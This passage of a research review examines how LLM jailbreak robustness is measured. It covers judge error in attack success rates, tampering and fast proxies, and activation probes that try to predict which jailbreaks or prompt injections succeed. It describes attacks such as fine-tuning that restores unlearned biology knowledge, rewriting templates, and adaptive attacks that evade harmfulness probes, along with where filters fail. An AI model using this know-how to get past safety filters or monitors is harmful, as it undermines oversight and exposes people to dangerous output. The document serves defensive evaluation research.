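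The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. Biroli fitted an average success rate per try, on a logarithmic scale, for two sizes of Qwen. With Granite as the judge, the rate was about 4.6% for the smaller model and 1.2% for the larger one. With HarmBench as the judge, it was 0.15% and 0.23%. The judges ranked the models in opposite orders even though they scored the same answers. These rates aren't a fair test of which model is safer, because Biroli used different amounts of noise on the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%.

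*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with human labels, using five attacks on four models, and concluded that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most ordinary refusals, and those are easy to judge. The paper also contradicts itself on whether about a fifth or four-fifths of the labelled answers were really harmful. Still, the judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, so a comparison of attack success rates can go wrong if any of these differs.

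The paper proposes to correct an attack success rate by multiplying it by the share of the judge's flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but does not account for successful attacks the judge missed. For Biroli's model, the correction would reduce Granite's 4.4% to about 0.6%, although the human check suggests that the original figure was closer to the true rate.

### How judge error can create or hide an improvement

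The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true attack success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look more vulnerable than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first model and 90% on the second, and it wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes on the first and 30% on the second.

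An update can have the same effect by changing how the model writes. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| Update A: adds warnings to its harmful answers | 20% | 60% | 2% | 13.6% |
| Update B: refuses with long explanations | 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |

After update A, the model gives harmful answers as often as before, but with added warnings. The judge mislabels many of these answers as refusals, so the developer reports that successful attacks fell by about 40%. Update B halved the number of successful attacks, but the model's refusals now discuss the dangerous subject at length. The judge mislabels more of them as compliance, so the developer sees no improvement and may abandon a good safeguard.

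Style does affect real judges this much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study whose two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

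### Whether using the same judge twice is enough

A developer might reply that the judge doesn't have to be accurate, only consistent. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. If the judge's two error rates are the same before and after the update, this is correct, because the false positives largely cancel and the formula reduces to

measured change = (TPR − FPR) × true change

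As long as the judge is better than chance, the measured change has the right sign. If the old judge's error rates in the table had also applied to update B, the measured rate would have fallen nine points, from 23% to 14%, close to the true fall of ten points.

Even then, the measured relative improvement can be far off when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose an update cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the judge keeps its TPR of 95% and FPR of 5%. The measured rate goes from 5.9% to 5.1%, so a tenfold reduction looks like a reduction of about one-seventh.

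The bigger weakness is the assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same, since safety updates often aim to change how a model refuses. When most attacks fail, the measured success rate is sensitive to small changes in the false-positive rate. At a true success rate of 10%, each extra percentage point of false positives adds 0.9 points to the measured rate. Erez and colleagues report nearly the same uncertainty ranges for all three models, but this similarity may come from the calculation rather than from judges being consistent across models. They say the width of each range comes from one agreement rate per attack type.

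Developers can try to correct for the errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an old formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the equation above for the true rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

To use it, people label a sample of answers and estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from those labels. When these error rates are estimated separately for each update, the corrected rates are 20% for update A in the table and 10% for update B, which are both right. If the developer reuses the old version's error rates to save money, update A gets 9.6% and update B gets 20%. The correction then increases update A's false improvement from about 40% to just over 50%, and still hides update B's real one.

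Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. He compared two language models on exam questions with an answer key and had other language models judge their answers. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting the scores with the same judge error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies when judges score jailbreaks.

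Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before applying the same correction to both. He warns that finding no significant difference doesn't prove there is none, and the samples have to be fairly large. Suppose people label 100 failed attacks on each version of a model, and the judge wrongly marks 5 as successful for the old version and 15 for the new one. The 95% interval for the increase in the false positive rate is about 2 to 18 percentage points, which is wide enough to hide a substantial improvement or make one appear where there is none. With 1,000 failed attacks on each version and the same error rates, the interval narrows to about 7 to 13 points.

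Some attacks need much less of this work. If an attacker wants a model to send an e-mail to a particular address, a program can check whether the e-mail was sent, however the model phrases its reply. Prompt-injection rates can therefore be compared more reliably than jailbreak rates, if the goals and attempt budgets match.

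## Experiments that predict a model's weakness to one attack from its weakness to others

If models that resist the attacks in a developer's test also tend to resist others, the test results give some indication of how a model will handle attacks nobody has tried yet. Researchers test this by setting aside some attacks or models, predicting their results from the rest, and checking the predictions. They have found strong correlations between weaknesses to different attacks across models that differ widely. There is much less evidence about two versions of one model, which is the comparison behind a hardening claim.

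### CLEVER, an early robustness score

Attempts to score a model's resistance without attacking it predate chatbots. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER, a score for image classifiers. They wanted a score that didn't depend on any particular attack, because a network trained to resist one attack can still be vulnerable to another.

CLEVER estimates how much an attacker has to change an image before the classifier's answer can change. Suppose the classifier's score for "cat" is 2 points higher than its score for "dog", and no change to the image can shrink this lead by more than 4 points per unit of change. Then any change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 units leaves the answer as "cat". In general,

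safe distance = lead / L

where L is the steepest rate at which the lead can change near the image. Calculating L exactly is impractical for a large network. Weng and colleagues therefore measured the slope at many random points near the image and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope from the sample.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds every pixel value before the image reaches an undefended network. With 255 levels the rounding barely alters the picture, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But its output is now flat between levels, so the slope is zero at almost every random point and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. This is gradient masking, in which a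 defence makes the slopes useless to an attacker without removing the weakness. Someone who gets a good CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied within months in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argued that the score is meant for designers who know how their own network processes an image, and that these designers can ignore the rounding step when computing slopes. When they tried this on a large image network with two defences that mask gradients, the average score against the most likely wrong answer was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the defences no longer inflated it. This deals with Goodfellow's example, but designers can correct only for masking they know about, and the sample may still miss the steepest slope.

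### Testing a model beyond the stress it will face

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the safety-factor argument from engineering to language models. Engineers design a building to carry several times the expected weight so that it can withstand loads they didn't foresee. Most attackers can choose only what they send to a model, but testers with access to the model itself can also change its weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If the model withstands this **model tampering**, it will probably also withstand people who can only send messages. Tampering is also a direct threat to models whose weights are public.

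Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers saved eight checkpoints, or snapshots, from each method's training run and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then ran attacks meant to restore the knowledge and measured success by how much the model's score rose on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing yields about 25%.

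Five of the attacks changed only the input. Three were automated searches for a string of text to add to the questions, one had a language model write and improve the added text, and one was a prompt written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks:

- perturbing the numerical form of the input
- perturbing activations inside the model
- pruning, which here removed the least important 15% of the weights
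- fine-tuning, or further training, on harmless Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning on biology papers, either by changing all the weights or by training a small set of added ones.

These are the test scores for the original model and the best checkpoint from four of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
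| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A developer who ran only the five input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but fine-tuning for at most 50 steps brought nearly all of it back. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty producing fluent text.

### What tampering predicted about input attacks

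Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of a table, and found that three such scores account for 89% of the variation across the 65 models and 11 attacks. Success rates for the input attacks were especially closely related, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Some of the similarity between attacks may arise because a checkpoint that has unlearned very little has little to recover, so every attack has a small effect on it. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with better unlearning, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

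On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks against that model. A developer could therefore have used the fine-tuning result as a conservative estimate of what the input attacks would achieve.

Fine-tuning can greatly overestimate the effect of input attacks. On the best representation-rerouting checkpoint, fine-tuning raised the test score by 40 points, while the best input attack raised it by 2. Nobody knows how much stronger fine-tuning is than next year's best prompt, so the safety margin it provides is unknown. Fine-tuning also recovered more than 30 points from every method that left the model usable, so it helps little in choosing among them. Gentler kinds of tampering were better for ranking the methods, because the success rates of pruning, harmless fine-tuning and the two kinds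 of perturbation tended to rise and fall with those of the input attacks.

Che and colleagues also fitted a linear model to predict the success of the best input attack, leaving out one unlearning method at a time to test it. With results from four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were input attacks and 0.83 when tampering attacks were allowed. Part of this modest gain may be luck, because they report the best combination of predictors, and allowing tampering attacks gives many more possible combinations.

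The exercise was also easier than predicting an unfamiliar attack. The two strongest input attacks had a correlation of 0.88, so either one predicted the other well. Che and colleagues note that real attackers may use less familiar attacks, and they suspect that tampering would then improve predictions more than it did here. When they predicted the average success of the input attacks instead of the best, tampering did not consistently improve the predictions.

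### An attack hidden from the defenders

The hardest test used a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Only the co-authors affiliated with the Institute knew how it worked. On the first section's scale of held-out attacks, this test counts as an attacker unknown to the defenders, while the five public input attacks count only as new families.

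Pruning and harmless fine-tuning still tracked the private attack's success, although the correlations weakened. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models, so the number of exceptions rose from one to five. The models are far from independent, since all 65 derive from one base model and 64 are snapshots from eight training runs. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of exceptions would be about 2.5% to 17%. With only eight independent trials, even finding no exceptions would leave a rate of 31% plausible.

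Prediction worked less well when the task changed than when the attack changed. Models' scores on the first test had a correlation of 0.64 with their scores on the Institute's own biology questions. After Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, most of the tampering results on the first test were only weakly related to results on the Institute's questions.

A follow-up experiment tested jailbreaks, which are closer to what most developers make hardening claims about. It used nine variants of the same Llama model, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning beat the best input attack on every variant except the compliant one. But there was no clear correlation between the models' vulnerability to tampering and their vulnerability to input attacks. With nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 before chance becomes an unlikely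 explanation.

The experiments also included Cascade, a private attack from Haize Labs that works over several messages. Models that were weak against tampering tended to be weak against Cascade too. But tampering was not generally more effective than Cascade, so a developer who relied on the safety factor would have underestimated this attack.

### Five minutes of testing instead of six days

Tampering is one way to learn about attacks that need a lot of compute from attacks that need little. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examines how little compute a test can use and still rank models correctly. The study ran six published attacks on 33 small open models, using 300 harmful requests. Together the attacks produced 727 prompts per request, and a model counted as broken on a request if any of these prompts worked. Each request took about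 29 minutes on a high-end processor, so a full test of one model would take about six days.

They compared the results with three quick proxies. The first was to send each request without a jailbreak, which takes about five minutes for all 300. The second was to write the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The third was to change the numerical form of the input directly, as in one of the tampering attacks above.

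Beyer and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 between their proxies and the full set of attacks. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. The 0.94 is for the plain requests, whose linear correlation was low, and the 0.87 seems to be for the numerical attack. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.83 for the plain requests, which means that they put about 91% of pairs of models in the right order.

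A model's compliance with plain requests is a poor predictor of how often attacks will succeed against it. Models usually complied with fewer than 5% of the plain requests, except for very weak models that the full set of attacks broke almost every time. Among the stronger models, a small difference in compliance with plain requests could correspond to a large difference in how often attacks succeeded.

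This proxy will also get harder to use as models improve. A model that complies with one plain request in 1,000 has a 74% chance of refusing all 300, which would tie it with every other model that refused them all. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests ranked models better than the other proxies only with at least 50 prompts, and they expect that number to grow.

Nobody had fitted the proxies to the six attacks, so each was effectively a new family. But all six were published methods, applied to the same 300 requests as the proxies. Beyer and colleagues also calculated the correlations across models they had already tested, instead of predicting the result for a model they had left out.

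### Predicting a new model's success rate from similar models

In May 2026, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, did make predictions for models they had left out. Their method assumes that models whose answers are similar will also have similar weaknesses:

1. Send a few prompts to the new model and to models with known attack success rates.
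2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the models' answers are.
3. Use these distances to place the models on a map, with similar ones close together.
4. Predict the new model's success rate from the rates of its neighbours, and average this with the share of the few prompts that worked.

The experiment used 2,622 prompts and 79 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of 200 random splits used 50 models to build the predictor and the other 29 to test it. With only five prompts per new model, the best version of the method, which adds a further statistical estimate, roughly predicted the true success rate, with an average error of 10.8 percentage points.

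The method was also good at finding the most vulnerable quarter of the models. Helm and colleagues measured this with AUPRC, a score that is high when the models flagged first are the vulnerable ones and few vulnerable models are missed. Guessing would score about 0.25, and a perfect method would score 1. The method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50.

The map contributed little to the 0.94. Compared with counting how many of the prompts worked, it reduced the average error by about five percentage points with five prompts but by only 0.3 points with 50. The result with 50 prompts mostly shows that a random sample of that size is a fair guide to the other 2,572 prompts in the same collection. Although the models were new, holding out prompts from the same collection is the weakest test of prediction across attacks.

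Helm and colleagues tested whether the map carries over to other topics. A map built from answers about one category of harm could predict success rates in the others, and a map built from harmless questions did about as well as one from a typical harmful category. They conclude that the map captures how a model generally behaves. This is plausible, but one of their two judges counted any answer of reasonable length as a success unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases, so the map may partly reflect how a model words its refusals. The other judge, a language model, gave success rates that correlated at 0.86 with the first judge's.

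### The gap between attacker and target

A model's vulnerability also depends on who is attacking, which none of these methods takes into account. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack 29 targets, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first retrained the attackers not to refuse the task. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using four published attack methods, and they counted only the highest of the four success rates.

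They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Better exam scores made a model both a stronger attacker and, in most cases, a harder target. They converted percentages with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a line for each target. The median line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

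For an attacker that scores 60% on the exam, the formula predicts a success rate of 65% against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%. It also implies that a model can become more vulnerable without changing. If the best available attacker improves from 60% to 80%, the predicted success rate against a target that scores 60% rises from 31% to 71%.

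The main test on new targets used closed models from Google and OpenAI that were more capable than every attacker. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each family of open models, and the Qwen2.5 curve came closest to the real success rates. This test predicted success rates for new models, but with the same four attack methods. Qwen2.5 was also identified as the best family to use only after the results were known. The Llama 3 curve gives lower success rates at any given capability gap, and a developer would have had to guess in advance which family its new model would resemble.

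Four early Llama models were much more resistant to attack than their exam scores would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the overall trend and suspect that unusually heavy safety training made them resistant. These exceptions matter more for a hardening claim than the trend does. The formula predicts attack success from exam scores, so a safety update that doesn't change those scores won't change the prediction.

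Panfilov and colleagues also predict that people will become less successful at attacking future models. They represent a human attacker as a language model that scores 89.8% on an exam. No people took part in the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that people learn from one attack to the next in ways these four methods don't capture.

### Strong models with narrow weaknesses

Two papers from 2026 raise doubts about whether results from a few attacks can predict the results of others. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports a test of 30 attacks on ten models, all run with the same software and judge. For the weakest models, almost any attack was a good guide to the others. All 30 succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the average success rate was only 9%, and 15 of the attacks never succeeded. But one attack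 succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%, and these two account for nearly half of the average.

A developer who tested GPT-OSS-120B with five of the 30 attacks, picked at random, would have had a 69% chance of missing both of those two attacks. This is compatible with the experiment by Che and colleagues, in which three scores reproduced 89% of the variation. One attack that works against one otherwise resistant model adds very little to the variation in a large table, so it can easily fall within the remaining 11%.

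*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), an October study of seven models, reports that larger models were not reliably more robust. This is weak evidence against the capability trend, because the sample is small and the result concerns model size rather than exam scores. The ranking of models also depended on how success was measured, as in Biroli's rescoring, so a proxy may predict the ranking under one judge but not another.

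### Why two versions of one model are harder to compare

Even a reliable correlation of 0.95 across many models may be of little use for comparing two versions of one model. Suppose the true success rates of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and a proxy measures each with a random error of 10 points. The correlation between the proxy and the truth is then

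30 / √(30² + 10²) ≈ 0.95

If we apply the same proxy to versions of a single model, whose true rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the error is still 10 points, but the correlation drops to 3 / √(3² + 10²) ≈ 0.29. The proxy puts two models whose true rates differ by 40 points in the right order 99.8% of the time, but if an update lowers a model's true rate by 4 points, it puts the two versions in the right order only 61% of the time.

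This calculation may understate the proxy's accuracy, because it assumes that the errors for the two versions are unrelated. If the proxy overrates a model, it will probably overrate the updated version too, and the shared part of the error cancels when the two are compared. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would rank the two versions correctly 81% of the time.

But the errors stop cancelling if the update affects the proxy more than it affects real attacks. Training a model to refuse plain harmful requests will improve its score on the proxy that takes the least compute in Beyer and colleagues' study, whether or not jailbreaks have become harder. Similarly, representation rerouting made the input attacks in Che and colleagues' experiment nearly useless, but fine-tuning could still easily recover the knowledge, much as Goodfellow's rounding step kept CLEVER from detecting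 a network's weakness.

Helm and colleagues provide some direct evidence that vulnerability is harder to compare between versions of one model than between different models. They gave Google's small Gemma 3 model 100 different system prompts and tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of these versions. With ten prompts per version they scored 0.73, compared with 0.84 across different models, and with 50 they scored 0.86, compared with 0.94. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80% across the versions, a much wider range than a typical update would produce, so comparing a model with its next release is probably harder still.

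The most encouraging result comes from Beyer and colleagues, who tested a Llama model at checkpoints from 1 to 300 steps into safety training. The proxies generally changed with the success rate of the full set of attacks, and plain requests were again the best proxy for ranking the checkpoints. A developer could use the proxies to decide when to stop training. But all the checkpoints came from one training method applied to one model, so the result doesn't establish that a proxy can compare two different safeguards.

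A more direct test would compare many models before and after real updates to check whether the change in the proxy predicts the change in vulnerability to attacks the developer has never seen. Ideally, the attackers would also study each update and try to get around it. Nasr and colleagues did this with published defences, but none of the attackers in these experiments did.

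## Experiments that predict which inputs will succeed from a model's internal signals

Researchers have examined models' internal signals to predict which attacks will succeed, because a developer can't use an overall attack success rate to decide which messages to block. A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, producing a large set of internal numbers that depend on the prompt. If some of these numbers could be used to predict that an attack would succeed, a filter could stop it before the model wrote any harmful text. A developer could also estimate how vulnerable a model is without generating and judging thousands of answers.

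### How an internal score works and how researchers usually test it

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input. Researchers train it on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and a filter then uses it like this:

1. Run the model on a new prompt and stop before it writes anything.
2. Record some of the internal numbers, such as the activations at the last token or the attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token.
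3. Convert these numbers into one score with the probe.
4. Block the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

Researchers validate the score by checking that it separates harmful from harmless prompts in held-out data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a typical example, uses a public dataset of prompts labelled benign or jailbreak and reports that the two kinds become reliably separable in the model's early layers. These labels describe the prompt, so a jailbreak that the model always refuses gets the same label as one that always works.

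Such tests can be too easy even as tests of harmfulness. Luo and colleagues put harmful prompts into simple codes, left the harmless ones in plain English, and got an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89 from their score. But a statistic that measures only how evenly a text uses different characters reached at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, their score dropped to about 0.5, so it had been detecting the code. They also cite *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) as finding that training and testing on prompts from a single source inflates AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the published prompts for one of their twelve attack families all contained essentially the same request, so a detector could catch the whole family and still fail on every other request.

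### The same requests, plain and rewritten

The score that Luo and colleagues tested ranked their 100 disguised harmful requests in reverse, with successful requests tending to score lower than failed ones (AUROC 0.220 for success). The experiment also included 100 harmless requests. Each request had a plain version and a version rewritten with a fixed template, such as a fictional scenario or a claim of authority. The researchers used five families of templates equally often on harmful and harmless requests, so the presence of a template gave no clue to the intent. They then had Llama-3.1-8B answer the harmful requests and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers.

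The score had to work on both plain and rewritten prompts. Many earlier scores are based on the model's attention at positions that depend on the prompt, so rewriting the prompt changes both where and what they measure. Luo and colleagues instead inserted three artificial tokens at a fixed place in the system prompt and measured the attention from the end of the prompt to these tokens. They trained the probe on 2,000 prompts from another collection and didn't adjust it afterwards. They removed the artificial tokens before generating the answers.

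Rewriting raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27, while the AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. The reported effects imply that the average gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests shrank from about 0.65 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale, mostly because rewriting lowered the scores of harmful requests.

The score also ranked the plain harmful requests in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.128, so the templates didn't create the reversal, although that figure rests on only five successes. Llama had refused 95 requests in plain form, and 23 of them succeeded after rewriting. The score ranked these 95 in reverse too, with an AUROC of 0.254.

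Luo and colleagues set the filter's thresholds using only harmless prompts, aiming for false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. The actual rates were 5.7% and 11.1%.

| Filter setting | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Successes among unblocked attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 27 of 100 (27%) |
| 5% false alarms | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 23 of 65 (35%) |
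| 10% false alarms | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |

At the 5% setting, most of the attacks that the filter blocked would have failed without it. A developer could correctly report that the filter stops 35% of attacks, but it reduced the number of successful attacks by only 15%. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes reporting a probe's detection rate only on attacks that produced harmful output, so that the defence gets no credit for blocking attacks that would have failed anyway.

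The filter still removed about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have with the same effect on harmless users. The last column also looks worse than it would in practice, because every prompt in this group was harmful. When Luo and colleagues added an equal number of rewritten harmless requests, the rate of harmful answers among unblocked prompts was only 0.7 points higher than under random blocking, down from 8.4 points.

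They also estimated why successful attacks got past the 5% filter. The filter would have missed about 53% of these attacks even without rewriting. Another 23% got through because rewriting lowered scores in general, and 24%, or about five attacks, because of the reversed ranking. At the 10% setting, the reversed ranking accounted for 53% of the misses.

### How far the reversal holds

A longer prompt could lower the score mechanically, because the model's attention is spread over more text, leaving less for the artificial tokens. Rewriting did reduce the share of attention paid to the whole system prompt, from 0.383 to 0.225. But the ranking stayed reversed after Luo and colleagues corrected for this, and prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in scores. Four other internal measurements, including one that inserts no tokens, had AUROCs for success between 0.145 and 0.248.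 Sampling five new answers to each request also made little difference.

Differences between the template families explain part of the result. If one family both lowers scores and works unusually often, it will produce a reversed ranking even if the score can't distinguish between requests within a family. Removing the average differences between families raised the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333 (95% interval 0.236 to 0.444), which is still below chance but a considerably weaker reversal.

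Luo and colleagues say the reversal persists across three target models, seven attack families and two judges, but their detailed results are more mixed. They calculated scores from Llama, Mistral and Qwen and compared each model's scores with the outcomes on all three. The six comparisons with outcomes on Llama and Qwen were clearly below chance. The three with outcomes on Mistral were inconclusive, but Mistral had complied with 68 of the plain harmful requests and 70 of the rewritten ones, so rewriting had hardly any effect to predict.

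They also ran seven published attack methods against Llama and used two judges, which gave 14 results. Six were clearly below chance and none was clearly above. Under Llama Guard, the AUROC ranged from 0.19 for one method to 0.48 for two others. Across these and the nine model comparisons, the pooled AUROC was 0.313, with an interval of 0.212 to 0.422. However, all 23 results draw on the same 200 requests, and the researchers calculate that they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent results.

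The second judge, Qwen3, counted only 14 of the 27 rewritten requests as successes and found none that Llama Guard had missed. The AUROC was again 0.220. Both judges are language models, and no blinded human check has confirmed their labels.

A developer could treat low scores as dangerous, which would turn an AUROC of 0.220 into 0.780, but this would work only on prompts already known to be harmful. In ordinary traffic, the lowest scores belong mostly to harmless messages, so a filter that blocked them would be useless. The developer would also need to know in advance whether the ranking will be reversed, and for some attacks it was close to random.

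### Why successful attacks can look less harmful

One simple explanation is that models refuse requests they recognise as harmful. If so, the harmful requests they answer will tend to be those they failed to recognise as harmful, and a score that relies on the same recognition will be low for those requests.

A model can register that a request is harmful and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the standard template text that follows it clustered by whether the model refused. The two signals were not always strongly correlated. Removing the template text cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting may weaken the signals their score uses and separately change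 the processes that govern compliance.

An adaptive attack can evade a probe that detects plain harmful prompts well. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts that an adaptive attack had modified.

### Training on outcomes instead of intent

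The model's internal measurements contain information about whether an attack will succeed. Luo and colleagues kept the same measurements but trained a new classifier on whether each attack had worked. On rewritten requests held out from training, its AUROC for success was 0.930, compared with about 0.77 for a baseline using only each template family's success rate. When the new classifier blocked as many attacks as the harmfulness filter did at the 5% setting, about 4 of the 65 remaining attacks succeeded, compared with 23 under the harmfulness filter.

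They then left out one template family at a time, and the AUROC was still 0.875. This is encouraging, but all five families consist of fixed text with a slot for the request, and three of them had only two successes each. The conclusion also depends on the labels. With Qwen3's labels, the AUROC on rewritten requests was 0.883, and there was no longer enough evidence that the classifier used any information beyond which families tend to work.

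On 350 prompts from a second dataset, WildJailbreak, the outcome-trained approach scored 0.725, while a classifier that saw only word frequencies scored 0.651. The paper's appendix describes this result as cross-validation, in which the classifier trains on most of a dataset and predicts the rest. The result therefore seems to show that the approach also works when trained on a second dataset, not that a classifier trained on the first dataset would work on WildJailbreak.

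In *BASIS*, a study of prompt injection, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same attention measurements. One detects whether a text contains an injected instruction, and the other predicts whether the model will obey it. The detection probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. But a detected injection may still fail. When Qwen3-8B had to classify the sentiment of a text, it ignored 322 of 500 injections under one of the weaker sets of developer instructions and all 500 under the strongest.

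A filter that rejects every injection would refuse all of these texts, even though the model would have carried out its assigned task. Under the weaker instructions, adding the second probe cut these unnecessary rejections from 100% to 12.4%, and 8 of the 500 attacks both succeeded and got past the filter. The two probes relied on largely different parts of the model. Qin and colleagues also trained the first probe on one type of attack at a time, and it detected the other five types perfectly. This is good evidence that detecting injections carries over to new types of attack, but it doesn't show that predicting whether the model will obey them also carries over.

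### What happens when the attack method is new

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* tests this for jailbreaks, with much less encouraging results. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and trained probes to predict which would succeed. They labeled each attempt by the model's answer, not the prompt's intent, as in the constructive half of Luo and colleagues' experiment.

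The first version of *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, from 2024, studied one model, Gemma-7B. When the test included the same attack methods as the training data, a linear probe correctly predicted whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed 93% of the time, and a small neural network 87%. The researchers then left each of the nine most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method averaged 64% for the linear probe and 59% for the neural network, where guessing would get 50%. On some methods the probes did worse than guessing.

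The current version covers five models and shows a similar pattern. On known methods, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. On held-out methods, it was often below 50%, and the average was typically under 70%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, for which accuracy on held-out methods was consistently higher.

The probes had still found something that affects the model's behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, shifting Gemma's activations in the direction that the neural-network probe associated with success raised the rate of harmful answers from 17% to 74%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 6%. A probe can therefore identify a real cause of success for the attacks it was trained on without identifying one that all attacks share. The researchers add that shared causes may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

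Luo and colleagues found that probes transferred well to held-out attacks, while the 35-method study found that they transferred poorly. The main difference is how much the held-out attacks differed from the training attacks. Luo and colleagues trained on four kinds of template and held out a fifth. The 35-method study held out whole methods, which differ far more from each other. Some search automatically for odd strings of characters, some change the spelling, and others put a series of invented dialogues before the request. The requests came from the same set of 300, so the poor transfer was mostly due to the change of method. The choice of model doesn't explain the different results, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B.

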